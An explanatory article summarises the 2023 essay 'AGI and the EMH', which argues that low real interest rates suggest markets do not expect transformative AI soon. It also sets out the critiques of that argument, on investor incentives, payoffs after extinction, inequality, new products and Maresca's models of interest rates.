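# Critiques of "AGI and the EMH" and whether markets can price transformative AI

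## What did "AGI and the EMH" argue?

*AGI and the EMH* is an essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish on what bond markets imply about the future of artificial intelligence. They published it on 10 January 2023 and cross-posted it to the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss risks from AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it.

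"AGI and the EMH" is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. It argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected such AI within a few decades, whether they expected it to make people enormously rich or to kill everyone. Rates were low at the end of 2022.

The essay later became an academic paper. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, released the first version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, in November 2023. A December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, puts more weight on evidence from many countries about growth and interest rates.

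*AGI and the EMH* won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a 2023 contest that received 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, ran the contest to find writing that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft added that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that they sometimes liked an entry for arguing crisply for a conclusion they rejected. The prize is therefore little more than evidence that a well-informed funder took the essay's challenge seriously.

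### Real interest rates and efficient markets

The real interest rate is the return on lending after subtracting inflation. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 5%, while prices rise by 3%, can buy about 2% more a year later. Most bonds promise a fixed number of dollars, so calculating their real rate requires an estimate of the inflation investors expect, and such estimates are poor. Since 1997 the US government has also issued Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a direct market measure of the real interest rate.

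TIPS yields are a slightly noisy measure of real rates, because TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary government bonds and investors want some compensation for the risk that long-term rates will move against them. Chow and colleagues judged these distortions fairly small and used the raw yields. At the end of 2022 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero in March. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real rate of −2.4%, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power over half a century.

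The case for treating such numbers as informative about AI rests on the profit motive. An investor with good reason to think a bond is overpriced can sell it, and will keep selling until the price no longer looks wrong. On this view, the price may still turn out to be mistaken, but it is the best guess available at the time. Chow and colleagues noted that after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, stock traders seem to have identified the firm responsible before any definitive public information existed. They also cited the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed in 1954 that shares in lithium producers had risen 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of other radioactive metals stayed flat. He correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium.

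Both cases involve single companies and facts that some people already knew. Forecasting the world economy in 2050 is a different kind of task, and the essay lists tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons among its suggestions for future work.

### The Ramsey rule

The link between AI and interest rates comes from a standard piece of economics. Consider a person who can either spend a dollar today or lend it for a year and get back 1 + r dollars, where r is the real interest rate. Money next year is worth less to this person than money now, partly because people are impatient and might die in the meantime. It is also worth less if the person expects to be richer by then, since an extra dollar does more for someone who is poor than for someone who is rich. The interest rate has to make up for both. If it more than made up for them, people would lend more and the rate would fall;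 if it fell short, they would lend less and the rate would rise. The rate settles where the person is indifferent:

1 = (1 + r) × β × E[u′(C₁) / u′(C₀)]

Here β is the weight on next year relative to this year, including the chance of being alive, and u′(C) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes C. E means the average over possible futures. Economists call this the Euler equation. Now suppose that consumption grows at a known rate g, and that each 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by σ percent. The equation then reduces, to a close approximation, to the Ramsey rule:

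r = ρ + σg

The term ρ stands for impatience, including the risk of death. The term σ measures how strongly people want to spread their spending evenly over time, a wish that economists call consumption smoothing. (In the academic version σ denotes the inverse of this quantity, so the rule there reads r = ρ + g/σ.)

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 0.01 and σ at 1, both common choices. With growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. For growth after transformative AI, they took the 30% a year that the researcher Tom Davidson uses to define "explosive growth". The rule then gives a rate of 1% + 30% = 31%. Real rates in their data, which go back to 1985 for Britain and to the 1990s for the United States, Canada and Australia, never went above 5%.

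Extinction risk affects the real interest rate through ρ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will be gone in a year, and that income will otherwise stay the same. A person who borrows $10 at a real rate of zero expects to repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to collect the debt. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the rate reaches 100%, at which point survivors repay $20 on a $10 loan. When the risk is small, each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the interest rate.

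The two outcomes people most often contrast in debates about AI thus push the interest rate in the same direction, so economists can use it to learn what investors expect without knowing whether those investors are optimists or pessimists. Stock prices lack this property, which is why Chow and colleagues leave them to an appendix. Shares in a chipmaker might rise sharply on the prospect of AI that serves human purposes, but they would be worth nothing after extinction. Even in the good case the effect is unclear, because a higher interest rate lowers the present value of future profits. The academic version adds that a government might nationalise the winning company, or that the company might not be publicly traded.

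### What the model predicted

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows the growth rate in advance. To allow for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive and whether it will be safe, "AGI and the EMH" returns to the Euler equation and gives each future a probability. In its model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with human ones, and humanity goes extinct. Otherwise, growth jumps to 30% a year. The 15% figure was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that has since closed.

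The arrival dates came from Ajeya Cotra, whose influential forecasts compare the growth of computing power with estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. Smoothed into yearly chances, her 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. With these inputs, the 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there is no prospect of transformative AI. The authors then tried longer and shorter timelines.

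| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| About 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | About 3 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 |
| 50% within five years | 13.0 |

Most of this pattern follows from the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived when the bond pays out. In the model, an extra dollar in 2052 is worth nothing if everyone has died, and almost nothing if incomes have grown by 30% a year for a decade. A 30-year bond therefore gets nearly all its value from futures in which transformative AI has not arrived. Under Cotra's yearly chances, the probability of this is about 37%. Cutting a 30-year bond's value to 37% of what it was adds about 3.3 percentage points to its yield. The full model gives slightly less because, if AI arrived in the late 2040s, people would not yet be rich enough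 in 2052 for the extra dollar to have lost nearly all its value.

The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb that each percentage point of yearly probability adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. A 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, so it adds about 13 points. The reasoning also explains why raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

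This argument depends on AI being as drastic as "AGI and the EMH" assumed. If investors were certain that AI would cause a historic boom, lifting growth from 2% to 4%, the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 would raise the real interest rate by only two percentage points. A low real rate is therefore much stronger evidence against explosive growth or extinction than against an AI that is merely very useful.

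### Long timelines, or a trillion dollars on the table

Chow and colleagues concluded from the gap between these predictions and the actual 1.6% that either markets are right and transformative AI is unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly wrong and real interest rates are far too low. They leaned towards the first possibility. They called their argument the best existing "outside view" evidence on AI timelines, meaning evidence that does not depend on a detailed account of the technology, but advised readers to treat it as one model among several. They were most confident that markets were rejecting timelines of less than ten years.

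The authors wrote that readers who preferred the second answer could bet on rising rates or borrow while rates stayed low. They estimated the money at stake using a bond's duration, roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. US government bonds in private hands were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years, so a rise of three points would cut their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run would account for slightly more than half of that loss. Counting only those bonds and rounding down gives $1 trillion, before any effect on shares, property or other countries' debt. The authors thought professional investors were unlikely to overlook a sum of that size.

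The choice between long timelines and inefficient markets leaves out a third possibility, that the pricing model is wrong. "AGI and the EMH" itself raises the relevant concept, the joint hypothesis problem, which the economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970. Nobody can check whether a market price is right without a theory of what the right price would be, so any test of market efficiency also tests the pricing model used. Here the model is the Euler equation with particular values of ρ and σ. If investors expected transformative AI but the equation misdescribed how they would respond, real rates could be low without timelines being long or markets being inefficient.

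Even with no prospect of AI, the model gives a 30-year rate of 2.8%, well above the market's 1.6%. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this as a known weakness of such simple models, which omit factors such as the extra saving people do to protect against an uncertain future. They asked readers to focus on the difference AI makes to the rate and disregard its level. But bond yields show only the level. Nobody can observe what the real rate would have been if investors had never heard of AI, so an increase of half a point or a point could easily go undetected, though one of 6.5 or 13 points would be very hard to miss. The argument is therefore strongest against the shortest timelines and much weaker against a 10% or 20% chance by 2043.

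Critics have attacked the argument at three points. Some deny that well-informed investors would move the price. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that a bet on short timelines only ties up investors' money until they are dead or too rich for the payoff to matter. Others, including the economist Caleb Maresca, deny that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates. In his model, which Marginal Revolution featured in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth is much faster but the interest rate is lower. A third group questions whether anyone can read the observed rate as a forecast about AI, since government debt, ageing populations and central banks also affect it.

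## Would investors who expect transformative AI move interest rates?

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish read low interest rates as a forecast, they assumed that investors would move bond prices by trading on what they know to make a profit. Critics say this fails for one of two reasons. Either hardly any investors have a view about transformative AI, so bond prices cannot reflect one, or investors who have a view will not act on it because they would not be able to enjoy the profits. The first objection applies equally to explosive growth and extinction, while the second applies mainly to sudden extinction.

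### Are traders thinking about AGI?

Jim, who wrote the top comment on Chow and colleagues' essay, argued that share prices predict the fortunes of companies well because they combine the judgments of many people who study products and managers for a living, and those who do it well get more money to trade with. But he doubted that anyone at a trading firm had a probability of transformative AI in mind when trading interest rates, and thought that any exceptions controlled too little money to matter. If he is right, interest rates don't reflect forecasts about AI.

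In the comments on Chow and colleagues' essay, someone who had traded interest rates for a large hedge fund confirmed that nobody in that market talked about AI greatly raising growth. The trader added that these markets rarely price in even fully known events more than a year or two ahead, partly because a war or a pandemic could ruin a longer bet. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, pointed out that almost all the world's money has some stake in interest rates, while the people betting on or against AI control almost none of it and have better trades available. He concluded that investors as a group had neither considered nor rejected transformative AI.

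Incentives in finance may help explain this. A commenter on a companion post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that most traders manage other people's money. These traders are paid to pick assets that will rise. No client pays an analyst to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that the client can decide whether to spend their money instead of investing it.

Chow and colleagues replied that the same objection applies to any unusual trade, since the trader thinks others have missed something and profits only once they agree. If that were a reason not to bet, nobody could profit by correcting a wrong price. They also denied that the idea was obscure. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years, thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year, and invested accordingly. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise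 that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who himself invests on the expectation of powerful AI, thought such investors were too few to set prices even for chipmakers, let alone in the far larger bond market. He estimated that probably less than $1 trillion was invested on the view that AGI will arrive by the 2030s. That is about 0.2% of the world's total assets, which are worth at least $500 trillion. Chow and colleagues suggest treating asset prices, crudely, as an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. If the holders of that 0.2% all thought the 30-year rate should be 13 percentage points higher, as the model implies for a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the average would rise by less than 0.03 points. Investors who borrowed to enlarge their bets would have more weight in the average, but probably not enough to make a noticeable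 difference.

One "AGI and the EMH" co-author objected that market efficiency does not depend on consensus, because the best-informed investors have the most to gain from trading. A commenter named Rohin replied by asking for a concrete scenario in which prices reflected AGI within 30 years even though bankers and billionaires considered it a fringe view. He expected the majority to take the other side of every trade. The usual answer is that investors who are right make money repeatedly, reinvest it and attract imitators until they move the price. But when a bet takes ten years to pay off, there is time for only one or two such rounds.

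Shulman gave the 2020 US presidential election as an example. Well-informed people bet that Donald Trump would not overturn the result, but for a while partisan money outweighed theirs. The authors answered that some of those markets capped each trader's stake and that government bond markets are far larger. Shulman noted that uncapped markets had also mispriced the outcome.

The objection that few investors expected transformative AI was strong in January 2023. Low rates were still some evidence that it was not close, since people with a great deal to gain had a reason to look into AI and mostly did not act. But as Rohin argued, someone who already knew that few wealthy people expected AGI soon would learn little more from bond prices. The objection also weakens as more investors take the idea seriously.

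### How quickly did investors react to Covid?

Early 2020 is a rough test, because Covid was a public danger of a kind that most investors had never had to price. Commenters under Chow and colleagues' essay disagreed about how well investors priced it. One, a journalist, recalled that a post on the EA Forum raised the alarm on 26 January and that by 6 February their household was discussing what to stock up on. US share prices began to crash only on 20 February.

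Others defended investors' response to Covid. The Dow Jones index had stopped rising in early January, and the crash began on 20 February, about three weeks before most of the public recognized the threat. The next day, at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases in a day for the first time. Until then, it was reasonable to hope that the virus would be contained. In a mid-January forecasting tournament among the online community that prides itself on having foreseen the pandemic, only one participant thought Covid was more likely than not to kill over 10,000 people.

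On the harshest reading, investors were less than four weeks late. That is reassuring if AI takes years to transform the economy, but not if there is a fast takeoff, a jump from ordinary AI to overwhelming superintelligence so quick that markets have no time to react.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, drew a different lesson from Covid. The investor Wei Dai made huge profits with put options, contracts that gain value when share prices fall, though he later lost almost all of them. He only had to guess that people would soon be frightened. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had predicted a crash, then an even steeper recovery, then high inflation. Knowing about the pandemic in advance would not have told a trader what long-term real interest rates would do, and the same caution applies to anyone betting on those rates because of AI.

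### The doom bet that nobody collects

Yudkowsky's main argument, in a comment under Chow and colleagues' essay, was that traders who believe AI will kill everyone can't profit from being right. Prices reflect expected events, he argued, because a trader who moves early gets paid when everyone else sees what has happened. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event occurs, likewise need an outcome that people can later observe and agree on. Nobody can run one on whether potassium causes weight loss, only on what a particular experiment will report. A price today is a forecast of what people will agree on later, and after extinction nobody would be left to agree on the outcome or pay the trader.

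He imagined AI news so alarming that 10% of bond traders noticed and 10% of those heard about sudden extinction. This 1% would not bet on it, because they would be dead before they could collect if they were right and would be fired if they were wrong. Traders who saw the danger earlier would not bet either, because they could not count on this group to push rates up. A week before the end, the best-informed traders would go on holiday with their families and leave their bond positions unchanged.

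Yudkowsky thought AI differed from an approaching asteroid because everyone could agree that an asteroid was coming. He did not expect such agreement about AI two years before it killed everyone. On his account, low rates show that traders do not expect most people to become convinced of doom in the next few years, which could be true whether or not doom is coming.

Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They accepted that the bet fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before prices correct, but wrote that anyone who declines the bet for this reason must believe in both a fast takeoff and very inefficient markets. Yudkowsky replied that he needed no unusual doubts about markets, given how they had handled Covid.

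Another commenter accepted his conclusion for a sudden catastrophe but thought a slower one more likely, in which AI first speeds up growth or makes terrorism and war more dangerous. If those changes raised interest rates, traders could take their profits and spend them before any catastrophe. Low rates could therefore still be evidence against a future in which growth or danger builds up visibly, though not against one in which life stays normal until everyone dies.

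### Jakob's money machine

In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, Jakob (2023) extended the payment objection to explosive growth. He assumed for the sake of argument that money would lose nearly all its value after transformative AI, because people would be either dead or extremely rich. He imagined a machine that takes in $1 and later pays out $100, plus compensation for the wait. If everyone knows this, the machine is worth $99 today, because a patient investor would pay that much and hold it until it paid out.

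Suppose the machine pays out one day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns it on the last day gets money that no longer matters, so it is worth nothing to them. The previous owner therefore cannot sell it to them, so it is worthless to the previous owner too. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to every earlier owner back to the present. An investor would buy the machine only if they hoped to find a more foolish buyer.

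A bet on rising interest rates could pay off before transformative AI arrives. Jakob accepted this but said the investor is then betting that ordinary consumers will see the AI coming early enough for the profit to be useful, and will respond by saving less. In an earlier comment, he had suggested that AI might be ten years away and that the world might notice only one to three years before it arrives.

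Jakob's argument is sound in the extinction case for anyone who expects no warning, but in the growth case it requires people to become rich almost overnight. At 30% a year, the rate Chow and colleagues assumed, people are only about 0.07% richer one day after growth takes off, so the $100 is worth almost as much to them as it was the day before. After five years they are 3.7 times as rich and, under the essay's assumptions about preferences, an extra dollar still has about 27% of its original value to them. If such growth raises interest rates as the Ramsey rule predicts, a bet on higher rates would pay early in the boom, while extra money was still valuable to investors. The argument therefore does not show that investors who expect explosive growth would decline the bet.

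Caleb Maresca, an economist, raised a different objection to the argument in the comments. He said that even a trillionaire might want to be a quadrillionaire, for prestige, political influence or a galaxy of their own. If profits keep some value after transformative AI, the induction leads to the opposite result: investors who know that consumers will cut their saving one day before it arrives should bet on higher rates two days before, which gives others a reason to bet three days before, and so on. Jakob replied that each dollar would still be worth far less than today. Otherwise, he added, consumers would have no reason to cut their saving, and the original argument for high rates would fail. His second point works well against people who think wealth will matter as much as ever, but it has less force against Maresca, whose argument only requires money to keep some of its value.

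Joel Becker, another commenter, thought the argument was too clever. He reasoned that someone who sees transformative AI coming should expect others to see it too, and could place the bet and then tell everyone. That investor would still bear the expense of waiting for others to be persuaded.

### Shorting long bonds in practice

Chow and colleagues proposed shorting long-term government bonds, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back at a lower price after interest rates have risen. One way to do this is to short LTPZ, a fund that holds long-dated TIPS. The fund had a duration of about 20 years, so a rise of three percentage points in real rates would cut its price by roughly 60%. Chow and colleagues warned that rates might fall first and force an investor to close the position before it became profitable.

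A commenter on LessWrong who looked into the trade found that borrowing shares in the fund had recently cost between 4% and 6.44% a year. Ten years of borrowing at 5% would use up most of a 60% gain. The commenter then spent nearly two months trying to sell a contract on interest rates in December 2032, kept lowering the price, and concluded that nobody was paying attention to it. A contract for September 2029 sold within days.

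The hedge fund trader also argued that central banks can resist a rise in long-term interest rates. If speculators pushed these rates up because they expected a boom ten years later, borrowing would fall sharply and the economy would weaken. The US Federal Reserve would then cut short-term rates and, if necessary, buy bonds, and the speculators would lose money.

These obstacles would discourage investors who expect explosive growth as well as those who expect extinction. They matter most to investors who think transformative AI is far off. Someone who expects it in 20 years would pay fees for 20 years to profit from a fairly small rise in rates, while someone who expects it in three would wait less and gain much more. The argument that profit-seeking investors would already have pushed rates up is therefore stronger against an imminent boom than against one in the 2040s.

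### Borrowing instead of betting

Borrowing avoids the problem of collecting a payoff later, because the borrower gets the money at once. Someone who expects extinction therefore gains from a cheap loan even if nobody else ever agrees. Chow and colleagues suggested that donors could borrow to pay for work on AI safety. People who expect to be rich also gain from borrowing, since they can repay out of a much larger income.

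Finding a lender is difficult. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay pointed out that nobody offers large unsecured loans that fall due in 15 years or more, because most people who wanted one would default. Some student loans come close. For most households, a mortgage is the only practical way to borrow a large sum for that long. Mowshowitz took out a 30-year mortgage at a fixed 2.5% in 2021, though AI was only a small part of his reasoning.

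Large institutions could get a similar result by selling the long-term bonds they already own. But hedge funds hold bonds because they expect the price to rise soon, and don't plan around income in 2045. Pension funds do plan that far ahead, but they must be able to pay pensions then if the world survives. One commenter thinks a pension fund that stopped planning for those payments because the world might end would come close to breaking the law. Its manager would also gain nothing personally from the decision.

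The benefit to an individual of acting on such a forecast can also be small. A commenter on LessWrong considered a woman with $5 million in savings and future income who plans to spend $100,000 a year for 50 years, then learns of a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. The example assumes that each 1% increase in spending is worth the same to her however rich she is, and that she can move money between years at zero interest. Her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that. This raises her expected wellbeing only from 82.5 to 82.9 on the commenter's scale, equivalent to about 3% more spending every year. Paying interest to bring the spending forward could easily wipe out the gain, so even people who accept the forecast may not bother to act on it.

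Jakob estimated that something like tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save to move interest rates. He noted that the world saves between a quarter and a third of its annual output, so even the richest investors cannot noticeably reduce the total by spending more themselves. If rates respond only to such changes in saving, he argued, they reflect the views of the upper middle class in the United States and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors. That conclusion applies whether people expect AI to bring growth or extinction, but it assumes that informed investors do not bet on rates, and his case for that assumption is weak in the growth scenario.

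### Buying AI shares

Shulman disagreed with Jakob's claim that investors cannot profit from short timelines. The believers he knew were buying shares in AI companies, expecting better returns than from betting on interest rates, and people who had foreseen the growth of AI had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. Such shares can rise for years even if AI eventually kills or expropriates their owners, as long as enough investors think ownership will continue to matter. Jakob accepted this, saying that his argument covered only the essay's two scenarios, in which extra money hardly matters after transformative AI arrives, and that he found those scenarios unrealistic.

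If Shulman is right, optimism about AI should raise chipmakers' share prices long before it raises bond yields. But in their companion post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called it futile to infer AI timelines from share prices. Besides extinction and nationalisation, they noted that the winning company might give up much of its profit, as OpenAI had promised to do by capping investors' returns. They also argued that faster growth could lower the whole stock market.

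If dividends D grow at the same rate g as the economy, shares are worth D / (r − g), and the Ramsey rule makes r − g equal to ρ + (σ − 1)g. When σ is above 1, faster growth raises interest rates by more than it raises dividend growth, so share prices fall relative to current dividends; when σ is below 1, they rise. (A note in the companion post has this condition reversed.) With σ = 1, the value used in *AGI and the EMH*, the two effects cancel, and the stock market as a whole would be worth the same multiple of its dividends whether investors expected growth of 2% or 30%.

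AI companies could still do better than other companies. A commenter whose tweet Chow and colleagues had criticised made this point and proposed comparing semiconductor shares with the rest of the market. Nvidia had risen about 161% in the less than a year since the tweet. The comparison removes the effect of interest rates, but it cannot separate a belief in transformative AI from a belief that chips will sell well, and it still does not capture expectations of extinction. In reply to their critics, Chow and colleagues agreed that shares might be a good way to make money from short timelines, even though they are a poor way to forecast them. Bond yields should in theory respond to expectations of both growth and extinction, but the people who most expect either have put their money elsewhere.

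## Would faster growth or extinction risk raise interest rates at all?

Even if every investor expected transformative AI and was willing to trade on it, real interest rates would rise only if people then wanted to save less or firms wanted to borrow more. Critics have questioned two assumptions of the Ramsey rule: that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, and that the whole economy can be treated as one person whose income grows at the average rate. They also doubt that people facing extinction would stop saving.

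### New products

Nicholas Decker argued in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that economic growth lets people buy both more of what they already have and things that nobody could buy before. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If goods kept the same price but improved greatly, a dollar would bring more enjoyment in the future than it does now. People would then save more, and falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI was coming.

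The television example is weaker than it looks. When a television improves but sells for the same price, official price indexes try to count the improvement as a price cut, and TIPS payments follow those indexes. To the extent that the indexes succeed, the improvement is just more consumption growth, and the Ramsey rule applies as usual. Decker's argument works better for products with no earlier counterpart. Someone who owns everything they want today gets little from another $1,000, unless it can buy something new, such as extra years of healthy life.

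Chow and colleagues accepted this possibility in the 2023 version of their paper, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell. If new products keep arriving, an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich people become. The prospect of explosive growth would then leave interest rates unchanged, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them. But the effect of new products would have to be very large. With growth of 30% a year and σ = 1, they would have to make each dollar 30% more valuable every year to cancel the effect of rising incomes.

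An EA Forum commenter who had raised the same point under the original essay thought new products had historically slowed the fall in the value of extra spending but had not reversed it. The commenter expected the same after an AI boom and guessed that most investors would too. On this view, interest rates don't directly reveal investors' beliefs about AGI, but low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect it soon. Another participant replied that AI might let people buy far longer lives than money can buy now, which could make an extra dollar more valuable. The first commenter agreed that this was possible, depending on what the extra years cost.

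Faster growth might also fail to raise interest rates if people care about how their spending compares with other people's. If they cared only about that comparison, growth that raised everyone's spending equally would not reduce the value of an extra dollar, so it would give nobody a reason to save less. Chow and colleagues replied that explosive growth would still raise rates as long as people also care about how much they themselves consume.

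### Unequal gains

The Ramsey rule can also fail badly if AI makes some people richer and others poorer. Take people with log utility, the σ = 1 case from the original essay, for whom an extra dollar is worth half as much if they spend twice as much. Suppose they also give next year 99% of the weight they give this year. If everyone's consumption grows by 5%, the Euler equation gives

1 + r = 1.05 / 0.99 = 1.061

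so the real interest rate is about 6.1%.

Now suppose that half of them will gain 30% and the other half will lose 20%. Average growth is still 5%, but nobody knows which group they will be in and nobody can buy insurance. The average value of an extra dollar next year, compared with this year, is ½ × (1/1.3 + 1/0.8) = 1.0096. The equation becomes

1 + r = 1 / (0.99 × 1.0096) = 1.0005

and the rate is about 0.05%. An extra dollar matters most to people who have become poorer, and everyone might be one of them. They therefore want to save as protection, which economists call precautionary saving, and this pushes the rate down.

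Inequality alone would not have this effect. If people knew their group in advance and could borrow freely, the future winners would borrow from the future losers until everyone's spending grew by 5%, and the rate would be 6.1% again.

The same calculation for explosive growth shows how much the interest rate depends on the size of the losers' losses. If everyone's consumption grows by 30%, the rate is 31%. If half gain 80% and half lose 20%, average growth is still 30%, but the rate is 12%. If half gain 110% and half lose 50%, average growth is again 30%, but the rate is −18%.

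Chow and colleagues gave two reasons in the original essay not to overrate this problem. First, wealthier investors have more influence on prices, so if only a small elite were about to become very rich, its wish to spend early would dominate. Second, they thought the economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

The first reply works if people who are rich today expect to be the winners, but not if investors are unsure whether they will win or lose, as in the example. The second reply is weaker because AI could raise output enormously while wages fall and most of the gains go to the owners of the machines.

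Their 2023 paper also discusses a standard result by the economist Iván Werning. In his benchmark model, the risk that people's own incomes will fall lowers the interest rate, but an extra point of growth still raises it by as much as the Ramsey rule predicts. This effect of growth holds only if the income risk does not change as the economy grows. AI that replaced workers would violate this condition because it would both increase output and put wages at risk.

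### Maresca's two models

Caleb Maresca has built one model in which the fear of losing wages to AI raises interest rates, and another in which it lowers them.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that transformative AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year and takes over all human work. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand.

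The number λ sets how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. When λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and the model matches that of Chow and colleagues without the extinction risk. When λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and higher values favour richer households more strongly. Maresca took the probability of AI arriving in each year from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users expected it sooner. The table gives real interest rates in the model's first year, before AI arrives.

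| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Households in this model save far more than usual, which would normally push interest rates down, but rates rise because only capital gives a claim on AI labour. A household that lends its money gives up part of that claim and wants a high interest rate in return. With λ at 1, households begin by saving about 80% of output. Because they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, none gains a larger claim than the others, and they all have less to spend. Maresca called these saving rates extreme and expected people to react less strongly in reality.

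The result depends heavily on the assumption that bonds give no claim on AI labour. If bonds counted as wealth too, lenders would give up nothing, and the interest rate would equal the return on capital, which falls in the model as savings grow. In reality, an investor who saw AI coming could sell government bonds and buy shares in AI companies, so bonds probably offer at least some of the same advantage as capital.

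In Maresca's 2026 model, interest rates fall even though growth speeds up. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate, the return on safe lending, falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect for holding shares instead of safe bonds, grows from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

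The main difference is that some people in this model live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets such as shares. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains that AI moves wealth towards people who own those assets. The wage earners, whose saving sets the price of safe bonds, may therefore expect to consume less even though the economy as a whole consumes more. They save in bonds because they have no other option, and their demand lowers the interest rate. If they could buy shares, an extra return of over 20% would be a strong reason to do so.

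In both models, people save more because they expect AI to take over their work. The interest rate rises if they put the money into capital and falls if they put it into bonds. Maresca wrote in the later paper that the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", so he does not think it refutes the earlier one. The finance newsletter The Breakdown quotes this passage in *AI could send interest rates higher*.

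Interest rates could also fall even if no one fears becoming poor. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they have. Their extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, even if most people expect to consume more. Economists have offered such models to explain why bond yields have fallen around major AI model releases.

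### Extinction and lesser disasters

A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the risk of extinction would make people save less, arguing that people should plan for the futures in which they survive. The commenter compared this to losing card players, who often play as if the one card that can save them will come up, since nothing they do matters otherwise.

The commenter gave the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers her $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over in two days. If the Earth explodes, she is dead whether or not she took the deal, and if it survives, she has lost $500,000. Counted this way, the deal costs her $250,000 on average, although she seems to gain $250,000 by giving up an average of $750,000 worth of property for $1 million.

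The two answers differ because the first values Alice's money in full even though she has only a day to spend it. The commenter is right that a day of spending is a poor reason to sell a house. But over five or ten years, she could retire early, travel or spend more time with her children, and those years would be worth having even if the world then ended. The objection is therefore strongest against a catastrophe that people expect within days or weeks, and much weaker against one that is years away.

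The prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors has the opposite effect on interest rates. Chow and colleagues noted that economists have studied this kind of risk at length and think it lowers real rates, because people save to have something left afterwards. Bonds that still pay out in a ruined economy are especially valuable.

With log utility, the same 99% weight on next year and no growth, the real interest rate is 1%. A 10% chance of extinction within the year raises it to 12%. If the danger is instead a 10% chance that everyone's consumption halves, the rate falls to −8%. If both dangers are present, each with a 10% chance, the effects cancel exactly and the rate is 1% again. Investors who feared both extinction and a war or economic collapse caused by AI could therefore leave interest rates close to normal.

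### Do people save less when they expect to die sooner?

Nobody has measured how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction, so Chow and colleagues turned to studies of people whose life expectancy changed. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached some places earlier than others. Researchers compared these places and found that people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them how long they were likely to live.

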